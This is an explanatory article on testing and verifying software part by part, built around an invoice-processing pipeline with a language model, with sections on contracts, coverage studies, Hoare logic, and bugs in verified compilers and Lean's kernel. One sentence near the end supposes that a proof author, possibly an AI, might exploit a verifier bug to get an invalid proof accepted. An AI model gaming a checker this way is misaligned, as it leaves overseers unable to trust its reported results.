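# Modular testing and verification of AI-written code and AI pipelines

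## What does it mean to check a system part by part?

Modular testing and verification means checking a large system by dividing it into parts, stating what each part must do, and examining the parts one at a time. Testing means running a part on chosen inputs and looking at the results. Verification, in the strict sense, means proving mathematically that a part behaves correctly on every input its description allows. Parnas (1972) notes in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that a 1970 textbook on systems programming already recommended testing each part independently before assembling the whole.

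Engineers check systems part by part mostly because testing everything together becomes unmanageable. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter of Google's handbook on software engineering, Graves describes a small social network with six servers, three databases and fourteen connections between its pieces. Testing every path through even that system is hard, and the number of paths can grow exponentially as engineers add services. The practice developed around code that people wrote by hand, but many systems now also contain code written by AI and parts whose behaviour comes from training on data.

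### A program that reads invoices

A company might use a small program to pay its suppliers. A file parser, written by a coding AI, opens the invoice file a supplier has sent and turns it into plain text. A language model reads the text and returns the net price, the tax and the total. A rule-checking function then compares these amounts with the company's payment rules and returns "pay" or "hold", and held invoices go to a person.

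Each of the three is a module, a piece that somebody can build, change and check separately from the rest. A module's interface is everything that other parts may rely on when they use it, which is more than a list of inputs and outputs. *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, which Parnas, Clements and Weiss wrote while redesigning the flight software of a US Navy aircraft, includes every assumption that one team may make about another team's module. The unit of money, for example, is part of the interface even if nobody wrote it down. If the language model returns a total of 125000 in cents and the rule checker reads it as euros, the program runs without an error message, because both parts handle whole numbers, and it holds a €1,250 invoice as if it were for €125,000.

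A specification states what a part must do, in words or in a formal language. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) separates two jobs: describing the task, and giving people a way to tell whether a result fulfils it. The equation x³ − x = 0 does both, since anyone can check a proposed answer by putting it back into the equation. The rule checker's specification comes close to that. It might read: answer "pay" if the net price and the tax add up to the total and the total is at most €10,000, and otherwise answer "hold". The language model's instruction, "return the total the company owes", is ambiguous when an invoice shows a deposit already paid or a discount for paying early. Many providers can force a model's output into a fixed format, which guarantees that three numbers come back, but *Specifications* points out that such formats mostly settle the syntax of an answer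 and not its meaning.

A contract specifies what a part assumes about its inputs, called the precondition, and what it then guarantees, called the postcondition. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains the idea with a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing to a customer whose package is too heavy. In software, a broken precondition is a bug in the code that called the part, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the part itself. If the rule checker's precondition rules out negative amounts and one arrives anyway, the engineers know to look in the calling code without opening the rule checker. Meyer also wanted either the caller or the part to be responsible for each condition, never both, because redundant checks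 add code in which more things can go wrong.

### Tests, stand-ins and oracles

A unit test checks one part in isolation, on chosen inputs. For example, one unit test for the rule checker would give it a net price of €100, tax of €20 and a total of €120, and expect "pay"; another would change the total to €130 and expect "hold". An integration test checks several parts running together, such as the real parser feeding the real language model. In *Testing Overview*, from the same Google handbook, Bender recommends roughly 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% tests of the entire system. Unit tests are fast, and when one fails there is little code to search. But they cannot verify how components interact. In the mix-up over cents and euros, the language model and the rule checker each pass their own tests, one in cents and the other in euros, and only a test that runs them together shows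 the mistake.

Often a part cannot run without another part that is slow, expensive or unpredictable, and the language model is all three. For testing, engineers replace it with a mock, a simple stand-in that might return €100, €20 and €120 whatever the invoice contains. *Test Doubles*, by Trenk and Bly, gives the example of a shop whose tests cannot charge real credit cards, so a stand-in replaces the card service and reports every payment as successful. The tests can still check that the shop rejects an expired card, because it does so before calling the card service, but they cannot show how the real service would respond. Trenk and Bly use "fidelity" to mean how closely a stand-in behaves like the part it replaces. Google had mixed results with mocking. After several years of heavy use, its engineers had many tests that needed constant upkeep and rarely found bugs.

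Every test also needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right. Simple arithmetic is enough to check the rule checker's output, but somebody has to read the invoice to check the language model's. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues write that a human has to make the final judgement when no automatic oracle is adequate, and that most industrial testers have no formal specification to check against. A partial oracle can save some of the labour. For example, a check that the net price and the tax add up to the total would catch a misread digit in any one of the amounts. It would not catch the error if the model copied all three amounts from last month's bill, reprinted at the foot of the page, because those add up too. This check is therefore not what Barr and colleagues call a sound oracle, which accepts only correct outputs.

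### Where to cut

Parnas argued in 1972 that designers should divide a system so that each module hides a design decision that is likely to change. His example is a program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

Parnas divided this program in two ways. The conventional design follows the order of the work, with one module each for input, rotation, sorting and output, and a fifth to run them in sequence. These modules share tables in memory, so the programmers must all know how the tables store the text, down to the packing of four characters into each machine word. In the alternative design, a separate module stores the lines and answers requests such as "give the third character of the second word of line five", and no other module depends on how it stores them. Parnas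 then considered changes that a maintainer might want. Changing how characters are packed requires editing every module in the conventional design but only one in the alternative. Postponing the sorting until somebody needs a result is difficult in the conventional design because the output module relies on a finished index, whereas in the alternative it requires changing only the sorting module.

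Hiding decisions also lets people reason about one part at a time. In the conventional design, a reader can't understand the output module without knowing something about input, rotation and sorting, because parts of the shared tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. In the alternative design, the reader needs to know only what the called functions do. Parnas offered this as a "subjective judgment", and his evidence was thin. It consisted of one program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and some class projects. When Parnas and colleagues later worked on the aircraft software, they could not find any sizable product whose builders had applied the principle consistently.

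Although the invoice program's parts follow the steps of the work (read, extract, check), it differs from the design Parnas warned against because each part hides details from the others. The parser hides the file format, the extraction step hides the choice of language model and the prompt, and the rule checker hides the payment rules. If suppliers move from PDF files to e-mails, only the parser should need to change, as long as it passes on nothing but text. If it also passed on the position of each word on the page, and the prompt instructed the model to take the number at the bottom right, the extraction step would depend on the page layout and a new format would break both parts.

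Parnas also observed, in a point relevant to neural networks, that his two designs could assemble into identical machine code. They would still differ in the descriptions of the program that people use to understand and change it.

### Three meanings of "decomposing"

An engineer can cut the invoice program in three quite different places, and people call every one of these cuts decomposition.

One way to divide the parser is to split its code into functions. *VERDICT* (2026) presents a team of AI agents that verify programs divided this way, with a contract on each function that stands in for its code. In *OSFoundry* (2026), AI agents build an operating system from module descriptions that list what each module relies on and what others may assume about it. An agent can then write one module without loading the whole system, which is too large for that to be practical. In *What You See Is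 What It Does*, Meng and Jackson (2025) expect renewed interest in modularity because, when a language model adds code to an existing program, it is hard to control which modules it alters and to keep existing functionality working.

AI agents may not divide their code into small parts when left to themselves. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) had agents build entire code repositories and compared the results with the original software. Working alone, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put everything in one file. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol used 21 files, and the original has 99. Working features broke mainly after an agent edited code that every input passes through, usually by adding an error check that rejected valid inputs.

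A system can also be divided into whole components. The invoice program is a pipeline, in which the output of one component is the input of the next, and at least one of its components is trained. According to Stoica and colleagues, many customer-service chatbots are built the same way, with separate components for looking up knowledge, understanding the question and composing the answer.

The remaining cut is an attempt to divide a single trained network, such as the language model, into sub-models, smaller networks that each do part of its work. This is much harder than dividing written code because nobody chooses the network's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate its output, for a purpose or writes down what a group of them is for. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs on example data come close to the desired ones. Networks do have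 visible pieces, such as layers, but Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, regard it as an open question whether these correspond to meaningful units. Parnas's programs came with descriptions meant for people, but a trained network comes with only the version that runs, so researchers who want to divide one have to discover its modules after training, if it has any.

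### When the parts speak for the whole

Whichever cut an engineer makes, results about the parts support a conclusion about the whole system under three conditions:

1. Each part has a specification.
2. The parts affect one another only through their interfaces.
3. The specifications together imply what people want from the whole.

Some specifications are more precise than others. The rule checker has a precise one. The parser has a looser one, perhaps "the text of the invoice in the order a person would read it", which is ambiguous when a page has two columns. The language model has a sentence of English. A test result is about as useful as the specification behind it, because when the specification is vague, two engineers can look at the same output and disagree about whether the part failed.

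It is hard to keep all influence inside the interfaces. Under Meyer's rule against hidden clauses, a caller that meets the stated conditions is entitled to the stated result, and nobody may impose further requirements. But Graves cites Hyrum's Law, the observation that users of a part come to depend on everything it visibly does, whether or not the contract mentions it. Suppose the parser puts two spaces between the columns of a table, and an engineer tunes the language model's prompt on that text. A later version of the parser puts in one space. The new version still meets its specification and passes its unit tests, but the model starts to confuse the tax with the total.

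A system can be wrong even when every part meets its specification. The company wants to pay each bill once, but a supplier sends the same invoice twice. The parser, the language model and the rule checker all meet their specifications, yet the company pays twice because none of those specifications covers earlier invoices. Parnas and colleagues tried to prevent such gaps by dividing each module into so few submodules at a time that the designers could argue convincingly that the pieces included all of its responsibilities. Where the specifications are formal contracts, proof rules can give such an argument a mathematical basis.

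## What do tests of the parts show about the whole program?

Suppose the rule checker in the invoice program passes its unit test on an invoice for €120. Strictly speaking, this shows only that it handles that invoice correctly, and nothing about an invoice for €121. There are usually far too many inputs to test them all. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that have 10 possible settings each. It has 10²⁰ possible combinations, and most budgets allow a few hundred tests.

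Much of a unit test's value comes from rerunning it after every change. If somebody rewrites the rounding of tax next year and breaks the rule checker, the test fails within minutes. An old pass stays valid only as long as everything the test exercised stays the same. *INFUSE Test Management* (Kaiser and Perry, 1988) describes a tool for large projects built on this rule. INFUSE combines modules in stages, starting with those that depend on one another most, and replaces stand-ins with real modules as it goes. If a test still uses the same stand-ins as before, INFUSE marks it as passed without rerunning it. This shortcut is unsafe when a module can give different results for the same input, for instance because it reads the system clock.

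### Adequate for the parts, inadequate for the whole

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a program has been tested enough. One criterion might require the tests to run every line of code, while a stricter one might require them to run every path that execution can take through the code. In 1986 Elaine Weyuker published axioms that any sensible criterion should satisfy, for example that an empty set of tests is never adequate. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, counts ten axioms, two of which concern programs made of parts.

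The axiom of anticomposition holds that adequate tests of the parts can be inadequate for the whole. More exactly, there are programs P and Q such that a set of tests is adequate for P, and the outputs of P on those tests are adequate tests for Q, but the same set is not adequate for P followed by Q. Two steps that an invoice program might use to share out a delivery charge are enough to show it:

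```
P:  if the invoice lists items:    n = number of items
    otherwise:                     n = 0

Q:  if the charge is to be shared: charge = delivery / n
    otherwise:                     charge = delivery
```

One test uses an invoice with four items and a shared delivery charge of €20, and the program correctly returns €5. Another uses an invoice with no items and an unshared charge, and the program correctly returns €20. Together the tests run both paths through P and both through Q. But the combined program has four paths, and it divides by zero on one that neither test takes, where the invoice has no items and the charge is shared. With ten such steps in a row, two tests could still run both paths through every step, but the program would have 1,024 paths.

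Antidecomposition is the reverse problem, in which tests can be adequate for a program but inadequate for a part of it. For example, a function might convert amounts into euros, with one line each for euros, dollars and yen, and a mistake in the yen line. If the program around it rejects every invoice that is not in euros or dollars, a few tests can run every line the program can reach without running the yen line. The mistake does no harm until somebody reuses the function in a program that accepts yen.

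Kaiser and Perry applied the axioms to object-oriented code, where programmers reuse classes (bundles of data and the functions that work on it). They concluded that programmers must in general retest a class in every context where they reuse it. Kaiser and Perry had hoped that a well-tested class would need little further testing.

Rosenblum thought the axioms true but of limited use. They show only that troublesome programs exist, which is the worst case, and they assume that testers satisfy a criterion completely, which testers rarely do. Rosenblum proposed judging the tests of a part against the inputs that a particular program sends to it. A tester might cover the dollar line of the currency function with an amount of $50. If an accounting program uses the function only for refunds, it reaches the same line with negative amounts, so Rosenblum's definition still requires a test of that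 line with a negative amount. But each new program that uses a ready-made part may require new tests of it, because the supplier cannot foresee all the part's uses.

### A failure rate needs an input distribution

The same difficulty affects any figure for how often a part fails. In mechanical engineering, a supplier can state the reliability of a component for a range of temperatures or loads, and buyers who stay within the range can use the figure. Hamlet, Mason and Woit, in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, argue that software has no equivalent, because its reliability depends on how often each kind of input arrives. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the shares of the different kinds of input, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the part's failure rates on each kind, then

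overall failure rate = h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + … + hₙfₙ

Suppose the invoice parser fails on 10% of scanned invoices and on nothing else. Scans make up 1% of the test set, so the parser fails on 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%, of the tests. Then the company takes on suppliers who send paper, and scans become half of the invoices it receives. The same parser, with no change to its code, now fails on 0.50 × 0.10, or 5%, of invoices, which is fifty times the failure rate in the tests.

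Running more tests from the old test set would not have helped. To be 99% confident that a part fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester must run it on about 46,000 random inputs without a failure, and needs a way to check whether each output is correct. Even then, the result holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution.

Hamlet and colleagues propose that developers publish a data sheet with a separate failure rate for each class of input. Whoever builds a system can then weight those rates by the share of inputs they expect in each class. The builder also has to work out the distribution of each part's outputs, because those become the next part's inputs. In their example, the first of two parts computes the square root of the distance between its input and 13. The second part fails on 10% of inputs that are zero or negative, on 2% of inputs above 100, and never on inputs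 in between. A tester who drew inputs evenly from the whole permitted range, about half of it negative, would see the second part fail about 6% of the time. When the second part runs after the first, it almost never receives a zero or a negative number, and about three quarters of its inputs are above 100, so it fails only about 1.5% of the time. Testing the second part in isolation overestimated its failure rate here, but could as easily have underestimated it if the first part had produced mostly the inputs that the second handles worst.

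The theory multiplies the reliabilities of parts in sequence to get the reliability of the system. This works only if the parts fail independently. Hamlet and colleagues point out that they may not, because when the first part is wrong, the second receives inputs that the calculation did not allow for. The theory also treats all inputs within a class as equally likely. If the parser's failures all come from one supplier's scans, a single figure for "scans" will be wrong whenever that supplier's share of the scans changes. Hamlet and colleagues could cite only one preliminary experiment, with the Unix search program grep, and described its results as promising.

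### How much does coverage tell?

Testers seldom know the input distribution, and nobody knows how many faults remain in a program, so many testers rely on coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. A line that no test has run is unchecked, but it is less clear whether high coverage means that the tests are good. Two studies at the same 2014 conference reached opposite conclusions.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random subsets, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They measured how well each subset caught mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate error, such as a reversed condition or a missing function call. For most of the programs, subsets with higher coverage caught more mutants. But bigger subsets also have higher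 coverage, so they then compared only subsets of equal size, and the correlation between coverage and mutants caught dropped to low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than the simple kind.

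The other study, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath and colleagues, 2014), started from the observation that a developer usually has one set of tests to judge, rather than thousands to choose from. Across 250 Java projects, each with its complete set of tests, coverage was strongly correlated with the share of mutants caught, and the simplest measure, the share of statements that the tests run, predicted it best.

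Gopinath and Holmes later worked on the disagreement together. They and their coauthors argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020) that fixing the number of tests was a mistake. Developers write tests to exercise features or expose bugs, not to reach a set number. Because test set size and coverage rise together, holding one fixed is bound to weaken the other's correlation with fault detection.

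Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults from Java projects. They built test sets by adding one test at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage. These sets detected the faults more often than random sets of the same size. Once no further test increased coverage, it helped to add tests that caught more mutants. But when they cut a set that detected a fault down to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault. This suggests that coverage is a decent guide to which test to write next, but weak evidence that the tests are sufficient. In the delivery example, two tests run every line of both steps but miss the division by zero.

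### How many conditions does a failure need?

The division by zero needs two conditions at once, an invoice without items and a shared charge. Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions behind 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared the result with earlier counts. No failure in any of these collections needed more than six conditions. If real failures needed fifteen, testing whole programs would be close to hopeless. In 15 years of medical device recalls, 109 reports had enough detail for a count, and tests of every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of those flaws. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives the example of a failure that occurred when the altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, still states in *Combinatorial Methods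 for Trust and Assurance* that all or nearly all failures involve between one and six factors.

Covering every combination of a few settings takes far fewer tests than there are combinations, because each test covers many at once. One test of the 20-input device contains 190 pairs of settings, and a tool that chooses the tests well can cover all 19,000 possible pairs with 180 tests. Covering every combination of four settings takes perhaps 20,000 tests, which is feasible if generating the tests and judging the results are both automated.

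Failures that need many conditions may be missing from the records, because people can only count the conditions of failures they have noticed and explained. The method also suits programs that respond to settings better than programs in which the order of events matters. Tests of pairs seem to work less well where parts meet. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, in which tests of all pairs of input values found over 80% of the flaws that kept the planner from reaching a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

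Testers also have to choose which values to try for each input. If they leave out the value that causes a failure, no combination of the others will reveal it. Kuhn and colleagues note that it took only one condition to cause the Ariane 5 disaster, a horizontal velocity higher than the previous rocket's.

### Two failures at interfaces

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. Engineers had reused the unit's software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One calculation, which had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so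 the number became too large and the unit shut down. The main computer then read the unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

A backup unit did not help, because it ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. Hamlet and colleagues point out that duplicate parts greatly reduce the risk only when they fail independently.

Ariane 4's flights had tested the conversion thoroughly, but only on Ariane 4's inputs. The software worked correctly only if the velocity stayed below a limit. The unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody had compared the trajectory with the limit. Engineers simulated entire Ariane 5 flights before the launch, but they used a stand-in for the unit. The same simulation with the real unit would have caught the error. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software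 on data from the actual flight and reproduced the failure.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, when it passed about 57 kilometres above the surface of Mars instead of the 226 its navigators had aimed for. The spacecraft had often fired its small thrusters during the nine-month journey. A program on the ground calculated how hard each firing pushed it, and the navigation software used those figures to work out its path. NASA's investigation board found that the ground program wrote the figures in pound-force seconds, while the navigation software read them as newton-seconds and so underestimated every push by a factor of about 4.45.

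Here the interface did have a written specification, which required newton-seconds. The ground program broke its postcondition, so a unit test could have caught the mistake if the expected answer came from the specification and not from the program's own units. The board found no sign of an end-to-end test. A suitable integration test would have simulated one thruster firing of known strength, passed the resulting file to the navigation software, and compared the calculated change in velocity with a separately calculated figure. Running the two programs together to see whether they finished would not have been enough, because the numbers in the file were plausible and would not have made either program stop.

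## When do proofs about the parts add up to a proof about the whole?

A proof would have caught the division by zero in the delivery-charge program, because it has to cover every input the precondition allows. Compositional verification proves a property of a whole program from separately proved properties of its parts, so nobody has to follow every path through all the parts at once.

### Proving one part

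In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) described a piece of code with a precondition and a postcondition. Programmers now call the three together a Hoare triple and usually write it {P} C {R}. It means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then R is true afterwards. Any piece of code, even a single assignment, can have such a contract.

For assignments the reasoning runs backwards. If r has to be at least 1 after the step r = r + 1, then r + 1 must be at least 1 before it, so r must be at least 0. For two pieces of code in a row, Hoare's rule of composition is

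if {P} A {M} and {M} B {R}, then {P} A; B {R}

When A runs before B, A's postcondition must logically imply B's precondition, but the two need not match word for word. For a loop, the prover looks for an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and stays true after every pass, so it is also true when the loop ends, however many passes there were.

These rules are enough to prove a small function that finds the integer square root of n, which is the real square root rounded down:

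```
isqrt(n):
    precondition:   n ≥ 0
    postcondition:  r*r ≤ n  and  n < (r+1)*(r+1)

    r = 0
    while (r+1)*(r+1) ≤ n:
        r = r + 1
    return r
```

For n = 10 it returns 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The invariant is r*r ≤ n. It is true at the start because r is 0 and the precondition guarantees that n is at least 0. The loop body runs only if (r+1)*(r+1) ≤ n, so the invariant is still true after r goes up by one. When the loop stops, its condition is false, so n < (r+1)*(r+1), which together with the invariant gives the postcondition.

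The triple covers only runs that finish, so a program that runs forever satisfies any postcondition. Proving that the loop stops takes a separate argument, which is easy here because r rises with each pass and cannot exceed n.

### Using a contract without reading the code

Suppose a program arranges n photographs in a grid. It uses isqrt(n) as the number of columns and divides n by that number to get the rows:

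```
layout(n):
    precondition:   n ≥ 1

    r = isqrt(n)
    rows = divide(n, r)      (divide has the precondition: divisor ≥ 1)
```

Hoare pointed out that the proof of a subroutine can serve as a lemma in the proof of every program that calls it. Hoare's 1969 rules did not yet cover subroutines, but an extension of 1971 did, as Apt and Olderog recount in their history of the method. The caller must prove the subroutine's precondition at the point of the call, and may then assume its postcondition. The proof of `layout` goes like this:

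1. The call to `isqrt` requires n ≥ 0, which follows from n ≥ 1.
2. After the call, r*r ≤ n and n < (r+1)*(r+1), and n is still at least 1.
3. If r were 0, then n would be less than 1, which contradicts n ≥ 1.
4. If r were negative, (r+1)*(r+1) would be smaller than r*r (for r = −3, the two are 4 and 9), and no n can be at least 9 and less than 4.
5. So r is at least 1, and the division is safe.

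If we replace the postcondition of `isqrt` with "r ≥ 0", `isqrt` still verifies, because r starts at 0 and only rises. `divide` is unchanged, so it verifies too. But the proof of `layout` fails, because it can use only n ≥ 1 and r ≥ 0, which allow r to be 0.

The code is the same as before and never divides by zero, but the failed proof does reveal a risk if someone replaces the square root function. One benefit of proofs, according to Hoare, is that programmers may replace any subroutine with another that meets the same specification. A function that always returns 0 meets the weak contract, so substituting it could crash `layout`. With the strong contract, somebody could put in a faster square root that meets it and not have to look at `layout` again.

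### What a part leaves alone

The proof of `layout` assumed that n was still at least 1 after the call to `isqrt`. That assumption would be false if n were in shared memory and `isqrt` counted it down to zero. The author of `isqrt` can't list everything the function leaves untouched, because they don't know what else is in the programs that will call it.

Separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic for programs that share memory, deals with this through the frame rule:

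if {P} C {R}, then {P ∗ F} C {R ∗ F}

The sign ∗ means that two statements hold for separate areas of memory. In separation logic, code may use only the memory that its precondition mentions. If C is proved with P alone as its precondition, C cannot touch memory that P does not mention, so any fact F about that memory still holds after C runs.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) uses this logic to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. Its specification for each processor instruction mentions only the registers and memory that the instruction uses. The paper gives the example of a function that takes a lock, adds one to a shared counter and releases the lock. While the lock is free, it "owns" the counter. Taking the lock passes ownership to the function, which must give it back on release. The addition may compile to three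 instructions (load, add, store), and without the lock another processor core could change the counter in between. The paper explains that the function can be proved correct without considering other cores, because no other proof can own the counter at the same time. This works only if the proofs of all the other code, and of the devices, follow the same ownership rules, and a final theorem then combines the proofs.

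### Parts that rely on each other

`layout` relies on `isqrt`, but `isqrt` needs nothing from `layout` once it has its input. Programs that run at the same time often depend on each other in both directions. Assume-guarantee reasoning handles this by proving that each component keeps its guarantee as long as the others keep theirs. *A Logical View of Composition* gives a simple version for two components:

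if component 1 satisfies "M₂ implies M₁", and component 2 satisfies "M₁ implies M₂", then running together they satisfy both M₁ and M₂

This rule is circular, and in general it is wrong. Suppose two servers each hold a copy of a switch that stops all payments. Both switches start in the off position, and each server repeatedly copies the other's setting. If server B's switch eventually turns on, so will server A's, and the reverse is also true. The rule would let us conclude that both switches eventually turn on, but both stay off forever.

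The same reasoning is sound for the property "stays off". Server A's switch stays off as long as B's has been off, and B's stays off as long as A's has been off, so both stay off. This is a safety property, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment. "Eventually goes on" is a liveness property, so there is no moment at which it has been violated.

To make the circular argument sound, Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* requires each component's guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than its assumption. Both switches then stay off by induction: they are off at the start, and if both have been off up to some step, both are off at the next one. The more obvious formula, "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds", is too weak when applied to a whole run, because it allows a component to break its guarantee at one step if its partner breaks the assumption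 at a later step.

An assumption also doesn't have to repeat the partner's entire specification. In an example from *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems*, one process controls a number a and a second process controls a number b. The proof for the first process assumes only that b does not change while a is larger than b.

The main attraction of proving things about each part separately is that it avoids checking every combination of the parts' states. Ten processes with ten states each have 10¹⁰ joint states, but only 100 states need checking if the processes can be checked one at a time. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe this explosion as the usual obstacle to checking concurrent systems directly. However, their earlier paper *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several sound circular rules are incomplete, meaning that some true properties of the whole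 cannot be derived with them. It also gives a rule that is complete. Lamport, who wrote the essay *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, came to doubt that dividing such proofs is usually worth the effort.

### Bugs in verified systems

Two studies searched for bugs in software that came with proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate source code into machine code. The researchers used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared the outputs of the compiled programs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote usually shows which, so nobody needs to know the right output in advance. Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow, because compilers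 may legitimately disagree on them.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. Six of its bugs were in front-end code that the proofs did not cover. One of these made CompCert incorrectly compare −1 with a number that is 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a 16-bit limit on one number. The assembler caught the faulty code from those two bugs.

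Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimisation stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors using Csmith, their program generator, after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence for the proofs, at least for the parts of C that Csmith used, which did not include strings, floating-point numbers or recursive functions.

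Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers store copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep them consistent. The team spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, partly by exposing the servers to duplicated packets, half-finished disk writes and spurious errors. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols.

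Eleven bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the operating system. Verdi's shim treated each network read as a complete request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Verdi could also lose data in a crash because it deleted the old snapshot of its state before the new one was safely on disk. In contract terms, the protocol code was correct under assumptions about the network and disk that did not hold on the servers.

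Another two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that discards duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report that a program with a false assertion had passed.

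Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since those systems are much larger and have far more users. The difference in where the bugs were is still informative, because the team searched specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

### The trusted base

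Most of these bugs were in the trusted base, which is everything that a proof takes for granted. It normally includes the specification, the verifier, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware, and the runtime, the support code that manages memory while a program runs. Even the square-root proof has a trusted base, since it assumed that integers can be arbitrarily large. On a machine with signed 32-bit integers, the product (r+1)*(r+1) overflows once n reaches 2,147,395,600, so the contract needs an upper limit on n.

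A bug in a language's runtime can affect every program that relies on that runtime. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* is about lean-zip, a compression library with a machine-checked proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. More than 105 million runs on random and hostile inputs turned up no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language and verifier behind the proof, and a crash in the unverified code that opens archives.

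The verifier can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every proof. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker. According to Lean's release notes (2026), nanoda did not share the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one that a proof could exploit at the same time. The developers fixed the kernel within days, but a later version of Lean had to fix another flaw for which nanoda had also accepted a false proof. An honest author is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, so these bugs matter more when whoever writes the proof, human or AI, is trying to get it accepted whether or not it is valid.

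It is also easy to lose track of which code a proof covers. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) is a developer's account of two cryptographic libraries, HACL* and the newer libcrux. In nine years of use, HACL* had two bugs in its specifications and more in a small amount of unverified C code. In February 2026 Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. But *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Four are in verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant. The other nine are in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

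Engineers can make the trusted base smaller, but this can require a much longer proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the bytes of the compiled xv6 kernel, so a compiler bug could not invalidate it. They still have to trust the proof checker and their model of the hardware, and they found a bug in the official processor description they had started from. Their proof, much of it written by AI agents, has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of source code, or roughly 240 lines of proof per line of code. *Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives a ratio of 8 for CompCert.

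### Properties that are hard to divide

Some requirements do not belong to any single part. Suppose the invoice program must answer within two seconds. If its parts run one after another on a dedicated machine, the sum of their maximum running times is a limit for the whole program. On a shared machine, each part's time also depends on what other programs are doing, which its contract does not mention. Aircraft engineers often solve this by giving every program fixed time slots that no other program can use, which makes time part of the interface. Memory can also run out. In one of the Verdi crashes, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack space when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Proofs can cover resources if the contract includes them. For example, IronFleet's developers proved that their messages always fit into a network packet.

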